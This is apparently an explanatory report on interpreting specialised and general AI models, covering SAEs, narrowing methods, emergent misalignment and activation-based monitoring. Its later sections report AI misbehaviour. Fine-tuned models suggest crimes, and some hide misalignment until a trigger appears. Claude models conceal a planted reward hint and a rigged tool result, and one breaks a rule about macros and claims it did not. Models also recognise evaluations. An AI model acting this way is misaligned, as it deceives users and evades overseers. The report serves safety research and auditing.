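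Most surprising model predictions are less useful. Lindsey and colleagues used classifiers built on several genome models to scan their 80 genomes, and found 305 possible prophages that were missing from the published annotations. They checked each one by hand for the genes that a virus needs, and judged only 22 likely to be viral and another 92 possibly viral. Many of the others were probably other kinds of DNA that move between bacteria, which can look very similar to prophages.

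Automatic checks can make unnamed features seem more meaningful than they are. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a domain foundation model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. At least 95% of its unnamed features tended to be active together with named ones, which suggests that they have some biological meaning. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups of features that tended to be active together, and these groups included nearly all the features, so an unnamed feature was almost certain to share a group with a named one. Kendiukhov accepts that a feature can be more than noise without being biologically meaningful.

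*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* still relied heavily on manual analysis by experts to work out what the model's features meant. Even an expert may be unable to say clearly what a feature represents, because a single feature often captures only part of a biological signal or several signals merged together, according to the review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026).

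### When features match the record but fail a harder test

A feature can match a database entry without representing what scientists want it to. Kendiukhov found that 52% of Geneformer's features matched an entry in at least one of five biological databases. Switching off 50 of them, one at a time, typically changed the model's predictions for the matching genes about 2.4 times as much as for other genes. These results might make Geneformer seem to have learned how genes work together.

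But genes can be active together without one controlling the other. Kendiukhov therefore used laboratory data from cells in which scientists had suppressed individual genes, including 48 transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. Suppressing a gene nearly always changed at least one feature, but the changed features matched the transcription factor's known target genes in only three of the 48 cases. Training the SAE on more kinds of cell raised this to five. The list of known targets is incomplete, so the true number could be higher, but Geneformer seems to have learned mostly which genes are active together.

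SAE features can also compare poorly with simple baselines. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) used SAE features from a small model of hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would die, based on the first 48 hours of each stay. As a baseline, they counted the events in the record.

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC, MIMIC-IV patients | AUROC, eICU patients |
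|---|---|---|
| The model's original activations | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| SAE features | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Counts of recorded events | 0.864 | 0.827 |

For the MIMIC-IV patients, the SAE lost so much information that counting worked better. An explanation based on its features would leave out much of the model's information about the patients. The SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.997 on complete records, but the end of a record may include an order for comfort care, which makes the outcome easy to predict. Sainsbury and colleagues knew to look for this because they understood hospital records.

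Sainsbury and colleagues also trained the SAE three times from different random starting points, and only 21% of the features reappeared. The strongest single predictor of death was a feature that combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white-cell count. A doctor would find this combination plausible, but another training run might not have produced the feature. They cite 30% for large language models, so this specialised model's features were no more stable.

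In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information and each unstable feature has little effect by itself, but the unstable features as a group reflect structure that reappears between runs. Similarly, two people could locate every point in a field using different directions, one with north and east and the other with north-east and north-west. A researcher who wants to name individual features should therefore train several SAEs and keep the features that recur.

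### Which models get opened?

These models are a selective sample, because researchers prefer models they can fully access, in fields with good records, and are more likely to publish when they find something. They also return to the same models. *PairSAE* (2026), for example, cites five separate SAE studies of protein language models like ESM-2. The cases therefore show that people can find meaningful features in some specialised networks, but not how often this would work in a network picked from a hospital or a bank.

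Researchers found checkable features in both AlphaZero's chess network, which covers one game, and Evo 2, which covers the DNA of all life. They could do this because people had already recorded a great deal about chess positions and genomes. The findings also don't show that narrowness made the models easier to interpret.

Many specialised models have no such record. A bank knows which past borrowers defaulted, so it can check a neural network's predictions. But it has no database like Swiss-Prot in which experts have labelled the meaningful patterns in each borrower's history. If an SAE found a feature that was active for only some applicants, the bank would have no list of known patterns to compare it with.

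## Does narrowing a general-purpose model make it easier to understand?

A bank that buys a language model for finance will probably get an adapted general-purpose model. Michaud and colleagues cite a similar case in cybersecurity, where developers built a specialised model from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1. Narrowing could make such a model easier to understand while keeping the ability of a general model, but that depends on what each method of narrowing leaves inside the model.

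- Further training, or fine-tuning, keeps all the general model's parts, and nothing in the procedure deletes what the model learned earlier.
- Pruning removes the neurons or other parts that seem least important for the domain. Developers usually train the remainder a little more to recover lost accuracy. The result is a piece of the general model.
- Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to give the same probabilities as the general model, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller and has its own parameters, but it may pick up the teacher's habits along with its skills.
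- Training from scratch starts with random parameters and uses only data from the domain, so the model contains only what it could learn there.

### A narrow skill that needed broad training

Training from scratch seems the cleanest route. Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, which is about odd and even numbers, shows how it can fail.

Each example is a row of zeros and ones, preceded by some switches. Suppose switch A controls positions 2 and 5, and switch B controls positions 3 and 8. The network isn't given this information. When only A is on, the network must determine whether positions 2 and 5 contain an odd or an even number of ones. When both switches are on, it must do the same for all four positions together. In the row 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1, the answer for A is odd, the answer for B is odd, and the answer for both is even. A network that has learned A and B separately can compute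 the last answer from the first two, because two odd numbers add up to an even one.

The real experiment had four switches, each controlling four of 64 positions, so the combined task depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, although they saw five times as many examples of it for the same amount of training.

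The combined task is hard to learn directly because partial progress does not improve accuracy. A network that had found 15 of the 16 positions would still do no better than guessing, since the last position changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The successful networks probably solved the simple tasks in their first hidden layer and combined the answers in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and just 19 of 40 succeeded.

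Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. But if a real skill does build on simpler ones in this way, a model with that skill will probably contain the simpler ones too, and understanding the model will require understanding them.

### Skills that share neurons

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general network and then remove the skills nobody needs. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

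To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of these odd-and-even tasks, then tried to keep the combined task from one family and remove the combined task from the other. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the error on the wanted task changed, and pruned those that changed it least when switched off.

Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, although a little more training restored it. Even when the researchers pruned as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted task, further training often brought back some of the unwanted one. In other networks, pruning could remove the unwanted task and keep the wanted one. Some of these networks differed only in their random starting point, so a developer couldn't know in advance which kind they had.

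A penalty during training worked much better. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted task, and added this to the error it was trying to minimise:

λ × (size of neuron 1 + size of neuron 2 + …)

A neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the squared parameters of two neurons add up to 25. If this total is split equally, each neuron has a size of 3.54 and the sizes add up to 7.07. If one neuron has all of it, the sizes add up to only 5. The penalty therefore favours using a few neurons and shrinking the rest to zero. After applying it, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they couldn't recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

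### Looking for the Python neurons

The results for language models were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues tried to narrow Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose model, to predicting only Python code. Pruning sharply raised the model's error, but further training on Python reversed the increase. The penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly less accurate, and it was more efficient to skip the penalty, prune immediately and retrain.

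For a given size and amount of training data, pruning gave a better Python model than distillation or training from scratch. The researchers call this finding tentative because they didn't tune each method fully. Pruning also produced a smaller network for recognising even digits than the other methods could at 97% accuracy. Pruning may therefore help people interpret a model by leaving fewer parts to examine.

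However, carefully choosing which parts to remove made no lasting difference. After a moderate amount of retraining, a model that had lost random parts predicted Python as well as one that had lost the parts least relevant to Python. There was apparently no separate group of Python neurons to keep, so an auditor can't assume that a neuron remains in the pruned model because of what it does for Python. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what their pruned language models could still do outside Python, so the models may have kept other abilities.

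Whether anyone can extract a good narrow model depends on how the general model's ability is structured, which the researchers leave open. If the ability comes from many separate mechanisms, each for its own task, a developer could in principle copy out the few needed for Python. If it comes from a single algorithm that handles everything, an equally capable narrow model might need nearly all of that algorithm.

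Distillation avoids the leftover parts, but the teacher's outputs can pass on more than the intended skill. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model, one that behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend, generated sequences of numbers. Training another model on these sequences could make it misaligned too, even after researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A related experiment gave an existing language model a preference for cats in the same way. Inspecting the training data wouldn't have revealed either trait, because the data were only numbers. A student that starts from random parameters may be less likely to pick up traits this way.

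### Subtracting the original model

The usual way to narrow a general-purpose model is to train it further. Unlike the other methods, this gives a researcher two versions of the same network that differ only in the extra training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used such pairs to study what the extra training changed separately from the model itself.

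They ran both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position. Suppose the layer had only two activations and the researchers used three texts:

| Text | Original | Fine-tuned | Difference |
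|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | (2, 5) | (3, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Recipe | (7, 1) | (8, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Football result | (4, 3) | (5, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Average | | | (1, 0) |

The changes in the second activation cancel out. The first activation has risen by 1 whatever the text is about, so fine-tuning has added a constant shift.

Minder and colleagues read this shift in two ways. They found the words that the model associates with it, which for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a multiple of the shift to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. When they steered the finance model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

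They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without access to the training data. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, and six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Six more had learned a game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats. A second AI model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents attempted the same task but could only question the two versions of each model.

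| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| The differences and 5 questions | 91% of models | 30% |
| The differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no differences | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 didn't require much. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could get it by either mentioning medicine or noticing that the advice was bad. Still, the differences alone clearly helped the agent more than 50 questions did. The method also worked when the researchers subtracted an earlier version of the model that hadn't yet been trained as a chatbot.

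### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favouring cake-related text whatever the input.

The researchers checked this by undoing the shift in three models. All three became worse at predicting the documents used for fine-tuning, so the shift had been useful for that task. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, where a constant lean towards cakes would only make predictions worse. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but it also did when they undid unrelated shifts.

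Mixing just 4,000 ordinary web documents into 40,000 training documents about a false fact made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. But the mixing also made the models absorb the false facts less well, especially one of the Llama models.

This matters for auditing commercial products, because most developers don't train on thousands of documents that all make the same point. Minder and colleagues tried the method on three image-and-text models that other researchers had adapted for biomedical, food and remote-sensing images. The traces were almost absent, but the agent could still describe the purpose in some cases, even though it could send these models only text, which made the task harder. Ordinary chatbot training also left little or no trace.

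Even a clear trace of the narrowing explains only what the narrowing changed. An auditor might learn that a bank's model was trained on risky investments without learning how it calculates interest or decides that an applicant sounds unreliable. Those abilities come mostly from the general model, which is no easier to understand than before. Likewise, clinical training made MedEmbed's features no clearer than BGE's.

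### Bad car advice and bank robbery

Further training on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves far outside that subject. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

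Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and showed that it isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to spot in a dataset.

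The effect can be strong in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite another group's 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent.

A developer who adapts a general model to one domain would rarely use only wrong answers, but a large medical dataset could contain plenty of outdated or careless advice. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were wrong. For insecure code, the figure was 75%.

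### Villains in the training data

Wang and colleagues explain the effect with an SAE they trained on GPT-4o's activations for text from its original, broad training. Of the SAE's 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the fine-tuning, then used steering to test which ones affected behaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other top features involved sarcasm.

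On this account, GPT-4o had learned from its broad training to imitate many kinds of character. Some of them are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so making those characters more active is an easy way to fit the new data. But the model also takes on their other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models with public parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering a well-behaved model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

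Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the main rival to the explanation based on characters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that fine-tuning does the most damage on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training data. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from the average scores of groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise, so predictions for a single prompt would be considerably less reliable.

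Li and colleagues also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the misalignment by about half on average, although the content was the same. When they simply told the original model to act evil, its behaviour showed no consistent relationship with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't just switch the model to a general evil persona.

One of their experiments shows that a fix found in one narrow model can make another worse, even when both come from the same original model and misbehave in similar ways. They took two copies of a model, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. The medical copy gave misaligned answers to 4.5% of questions. Removing the direction in its activations that they had linked to its own misalignment reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction they had found in the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.3%.

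The two explanations may be partly compatible, because a persona could become more active on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations from before the fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the model behaved on different questions afterwards, which leaves plenty of room for other causes. In November 2026, the benchmark paper *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the reason for the effect as contested.

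Both groups had to study the general model to explain the effects of the narrow training. The personas came from GPT-4o's broad training, and the distances came from a model that hadn't yet seen any bad advice. Someone who looked only at 6,000 answers about cars would have had little reason to expect a model trained on them to suggest robbing a bank.

### When the change goes into hiding

Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment easy to reverse. After they trained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers on their tests were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well.

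Dubiński and colleagues repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models passed the standard tests. But the models gave misaligned answers again when asked to reply with a Python string, a format that resembles the original coding tasks.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the questions included the request for a Python string, 25% of its answers were misaligned. With the same request, the figure was still 22% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road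 trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

This makes the fading traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments less reassuring. When they retrained the models on a mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations, the traces weakened but most of the misalignment remained. A faint trace can therefore result from varied training data even when the training did harm.

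SAE features may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests found any misaligned answers. They knew which feature to watch, though, because they had already found it in models whose bad behaviour was obvious.

### What narrowing does for ability

People usually adapt a model to make it better at their subject, so they might accept an opaque model if it performed better. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, September 2026) compared general and specialised models on 204 written questions from the US astronomy Olympiad. GPT-5 scored each answer 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

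| Model | Kind | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General-purpose | 0.65 |
| AstroSage 70B | Adapted to astronomy | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General-purpose | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General-purpose | 0.26 |

AstroSage 70B scored 0.07 higher than Llama 3.1 70B, the nearest general model of its size in the comparison. With 204 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so some of the gap could be luck. The results for small models were mixed. AstroSage 8B scored 0.08 higher than its general counterpart, but that counterpart scored only 0.02, less than a Llama model with an eighth as many parameters. AstroLLaMA, an older astronomy model, scored slightly lower than the general model of its size.

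The strongest general models scored about twice as high as AstroSage 70B. Lama and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because nobody had adapted the strongest general models to astronomy. The Olympiad questions are also public, so any of the models may have seen them in training. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the ranking of the top models stayed the same, but GPT-OSS 20B rose from 0.33 to 0.49, compared with 0.36 for AstroSage 70B.

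The medical comparison of MedEmbed with BGE was a cleaner test, and MedEmbed was no better at finding clinical passages. Together with the astronomy results, this suggests that light adaptation adds little and that a strong general model can outperform a specialised one. These results don't rule out a large benefit from adapting the strongest current models.

Lama and colleagues mention other reasons to choose a specialised model. A laboratory can run AstroSage on its own computers, keep its data private and repeat an experiment later with exactly the same model. It could also inspect the activations, which it can't do with GPT-5.5. These advantages come from having the model's parameters, not from the astronomy training. GPT-OSS 120B offers them too, because its parameters are public, and it scored nearly twice as high as AstroSage.

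## How well can a general-purpose model be explained within one domain?

Narrowing a model may leave it just as hard to understand, so some researchers keep the general-purpose model and narrow the explanation instead. A hospital that uses a language model only for medical questions needs to understand only what the model does with symptoms, drugs and test results. A tool made for medical text might explain this better than one made for all kinds of text.

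### A feature list for medicine

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a fixed number of features. If researchers train it on all kinds of text, most of its features will represent common patterns, and rarer patterns may get none. For example, Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite this example and propose training SAEs on a single field. They ran two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical question-answer pairs, roughly 50 million tokens, and trained SAEs on the activations from one layer. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind had trained on broad text for the same models.

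Their first measure was the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (variance of the errors / variance of the activations)

Suppose an activation is 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens, and the SAE reconstructs it as 3, 4, 6 and 7. The activations have a variance of 5 and the errors have a variance of 0.5, so the SAE explains 90% of the variance. An SAE that gave the average, 5, every time would explain none of it. By this measure, the medical SAEs scored about 15–20% higher than the Gemma Scope ones, regardless of how many features they could use at once.

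The second measure, loss recovered, shows how much the reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. The researchers put the reconstructed activations back into Gemma and checked how well it still predicted text. For example, if Gemma's prediction error were normally 2.0, 10.0 with every activation in the layer set to zero, and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE would have avoided 7.6 of the 8.0 points of added error, or 95%. The medical SAEs did better on this measure too.

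A high figure for loss recovered can be misleading because the score is relative to wiping out a whole layer, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. O'Neill and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

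The medical SAEs also had more medical features. These are some of the AI-written descriptions that O'Neill and colleagues give as examples, with F1 scores for how well each one predicts when its feature is active:

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
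| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |

A doctor would find the left-hand list far more useful, although the scores are about the same. A feature for "often" is clear but explains almost nothing about a diagnosis. The medical SAE also had such features, including one for prepositions and another called "lapse" that covered both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed womb. O'Neill and colleagues also report higher overall scores for the medical features, but in that comparison the medical SAE had about 65,000 features and the broad one about 32,000.

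They conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn every feature a domain requires, but their analysis of the errors doesn't settle this. They tested whether a weighted sum of the activations could predict what each SAE had missed. If it could, that would suggest the SAE had missed some simple features. As they had hoped, the medical SAEs' errors were less predictable than Gemma Scope's. But even with the best such prediction added to the reconstruction, the medical SAEs left more of the activations unexplained than Gemma Scope did.

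### How much of the gain comes from the test?

O'Neill and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder on 49 million tokens, then scored its features using 49 million tokens from the same dataset. They describe no test on medical text kept out of the training data or on text from outside medicine.

The dataset is also narrower than "medical text" suggests. About 94% of it comes from one collection of multiple-choice medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers put everything into a uniform format. An SAE trained on 195,000 examples in that format has an advantage over Gemma Scope that is unrelated to medicine. The gain might be considerably smaller on doctors' notes, which contain abbreviations and half-sentences.

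A fairer test would use two kinds of SAE and two kinds of text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) ran one a month earlier with a different model, Qwen 2.5, in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE on general web text, then trained it further on United Nations debates. In a separate approach, they left the general SAE unchanged and added a small second SAE with 1,024 features, which learned to reconstruct only what the first had missed. The figures are shares of variance explained.

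| SAE | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Retrained on UN debates | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| General plus small addition | 0.719 | 0.774 |

Retraining halved the unexplained variance on the debates, so a domain SAE can have an advantage on text from its own field. Retraining also made the SAE much worse on everything else, even though it used more features per token there than before. The small addition gave about half the benefit with almost no drawback.

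The benefit also depends on how unusual the domain is. The general SAE was nearly as good on UN debates as on ordinary web text, but it explained only 0.571 of the variance on chemistry and 0.455 on Russian text. The additions raised these figures to 0.716 and 0.725. A domain-specific SAE might therefore help a laboratory a lot but may do little for a bank whose customers write ordinary English.

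These experiments measure reconstruction, which is a weak guide to interpretability because some SAEs can reconstruct activations well even in a network with random parameters.

Some researchers have studied a domain without training a new SAE. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) studied how Gemma 2 handles financial text using general SAEs that Google DeepMind had already released. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) located clinical concepts in the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma models using a classification system that medical experts maintain, and tested whether those concepts affected the models' behaviour. So far it has done this only for the classification's broad chapters, not for individual diseases. Still, a general-purpose model evidently contains medical structure that people can look for with a medical vocabulary.

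### When the answer draws on something else

People often choose a general-purpose model because it can combine knowledge from several fields. Suppose a patient asks how to space insulin doses while fasting for Ramadan on a flight across eight time zones. A good answer requires knowledge of religion, geography and arithmetic as well as medicine, and an SAE trained on medical exams may have no features for most of that.

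*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem geometrically. Text from one source tends to use certain directions in a model's activations, and an SAE trained on that text learns features along those directions. Other text may use different ones. Suppose a layer has three activations and medical text changes only the first two. An SAE trained on that text could have features that never involve the third. If a question about flight times then produces the activations (3, 0, 4), the SAE can reconstruct them as (3, 0, 0) at best. An explanation based on those features would leave out 16 of the 25 units of squared length, or 64%.

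Lim and colleagues propose rotating the SAE's features towards the directions that the new text uses, which needs only a sample of activations and no retraining. In their tests, this produced explanations at least as faithful as those from full retraining. However, a rotated feature has a new effect on the model, so a label such as "kidney stones" may no longer fit. They acknowledge that keeping the same pattern of activity doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

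An SAE can also fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), an SAE was trained on inputs that paired the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. It failed to reconstruct the missing pair, even with full supervision. A slower method, which searches for the best combination of features for each input, succeeded. Rare combinations of disease and treatment are common in medicine, so this is a practical concern for hospitals.

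An auditor could monitor the SAE's reconstruction error and distrust the explanation whenever the error is high. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) tried this with an image model, using the SAE to adjust the model's output only when the SAE fitted the image well. But a small error doesn't prove that the features include everything important. In another image study, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a simple classifier recognised categories almost perfectly from the original activations, with an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897. Some of that gap is because the classifier used more information from labels.

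The most serious omission from a domain-specific SAE may be behaviour unrelated to the domain. OpenAI's researchers used an SAE trained on broad text to find the "toxic persona" feature behind GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. An SAE trained on exam questions might not have learned this feature, because exam questions contain few villains. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues mention that SAEs trained on ordinary text had no features for a chatbot's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data did. An auditor who wants to know whether a medical chatbot is safe, and not just how it handles medicine, will therefore need a broad tool as well.

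### Asking the model to explain itself

Unlike a scorecard or a tumour detector, a language model can state reasons for its answers in words. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If these explanations were faithful, the most general models would be the easiest to understand, and a loan officer could simply ask the model to explain a decision.

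A model's stated reasons for an answer often don't reflect what produced it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. In some trials, the model's instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without that line and almost always gave an even one with it, but it never mentioned the reward. The behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt, so the test doesn't establish a general rate.

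In another test, a calculator was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without saying that the tool had returned a different number, which gave the user a false impression of where the answer came from. In a third case, an early version of Claude Mythos had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it hadn't.

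*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) cites three other studies in which a model's written reasoning did not match its internal computation. One, by Arcuschin and colleagues, found such mismatches on ordinary questions without any planted clue.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a problem is too hard to solve without it, because the model then depends on the steps it writes down. This protection is getting weaker. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

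On the bank's scorecard, the +1.1 for missed payments is part of the calculation that produced the score. A language model's explanation, such as "I was concerned about the missed payments", is another output of the model, so the bank would have to check it, for example by removing the missed payments and seeing whether the decision changes.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic, tried to get a description from the activations instead. They made two copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the text must carry information about the activations.

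The researchers first trained the copies on summaries of the text the model had been reading. At that stage the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Unlike an SAE, the method has no fixed list of features that somebody must interpret.

The training doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even to mean what they appear to mean, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code.

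The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was preparing to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into activations and used them to steer the model. The poem then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

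Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one investigation, the tool's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, which made the researchers suspect the training data. They found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These patterns are useful for reading the output, but the researchers found them using claims about the input text, which anyone can check. An auditor would most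 like to verify claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked against any text.

The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly. In safety tests, Opus 4.6 almost never wrote that it might be under evaluation, but the descriptions often suggested that it represented this possibility. The descriptions suggested this less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

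A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, describes the concepts at a layer with a list of words instead of paragraphs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present it as an early result.

None of these tools was made for a particular domain. If a hospital applied one to a model's answers about drugs, it might detect an influence from outside medicine that a medical SAE could miss.

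### From full accounts to alarms

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey says that over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Anthropic's team changed partly because misaligned behaviour needs to be caught as it happens. Lindsey also considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's activations, because the model's written reasoning may become less revealing.

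A monitor needs much less than a full explanation, because it only has to answer one question, such as whether an AI agent is about to do something risky. The explanation can therefore be limited to that question, rather than to a subject as in the work of O'Neill and colleagues.

Barclays has built a monitor of this kind, a research system that reads the internals of agents based on language models and flags risky actions before they happen (Mannix (2026), *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*). Two of the bank's quantitative analysts, Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, discuss the method in a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. Their technical paper, *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater (2026)), covers tracing the computation inside financial language models, and a May 2025 preprint of it describes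 how SAEs can separate the concepts mixed together in a language model's neurons.

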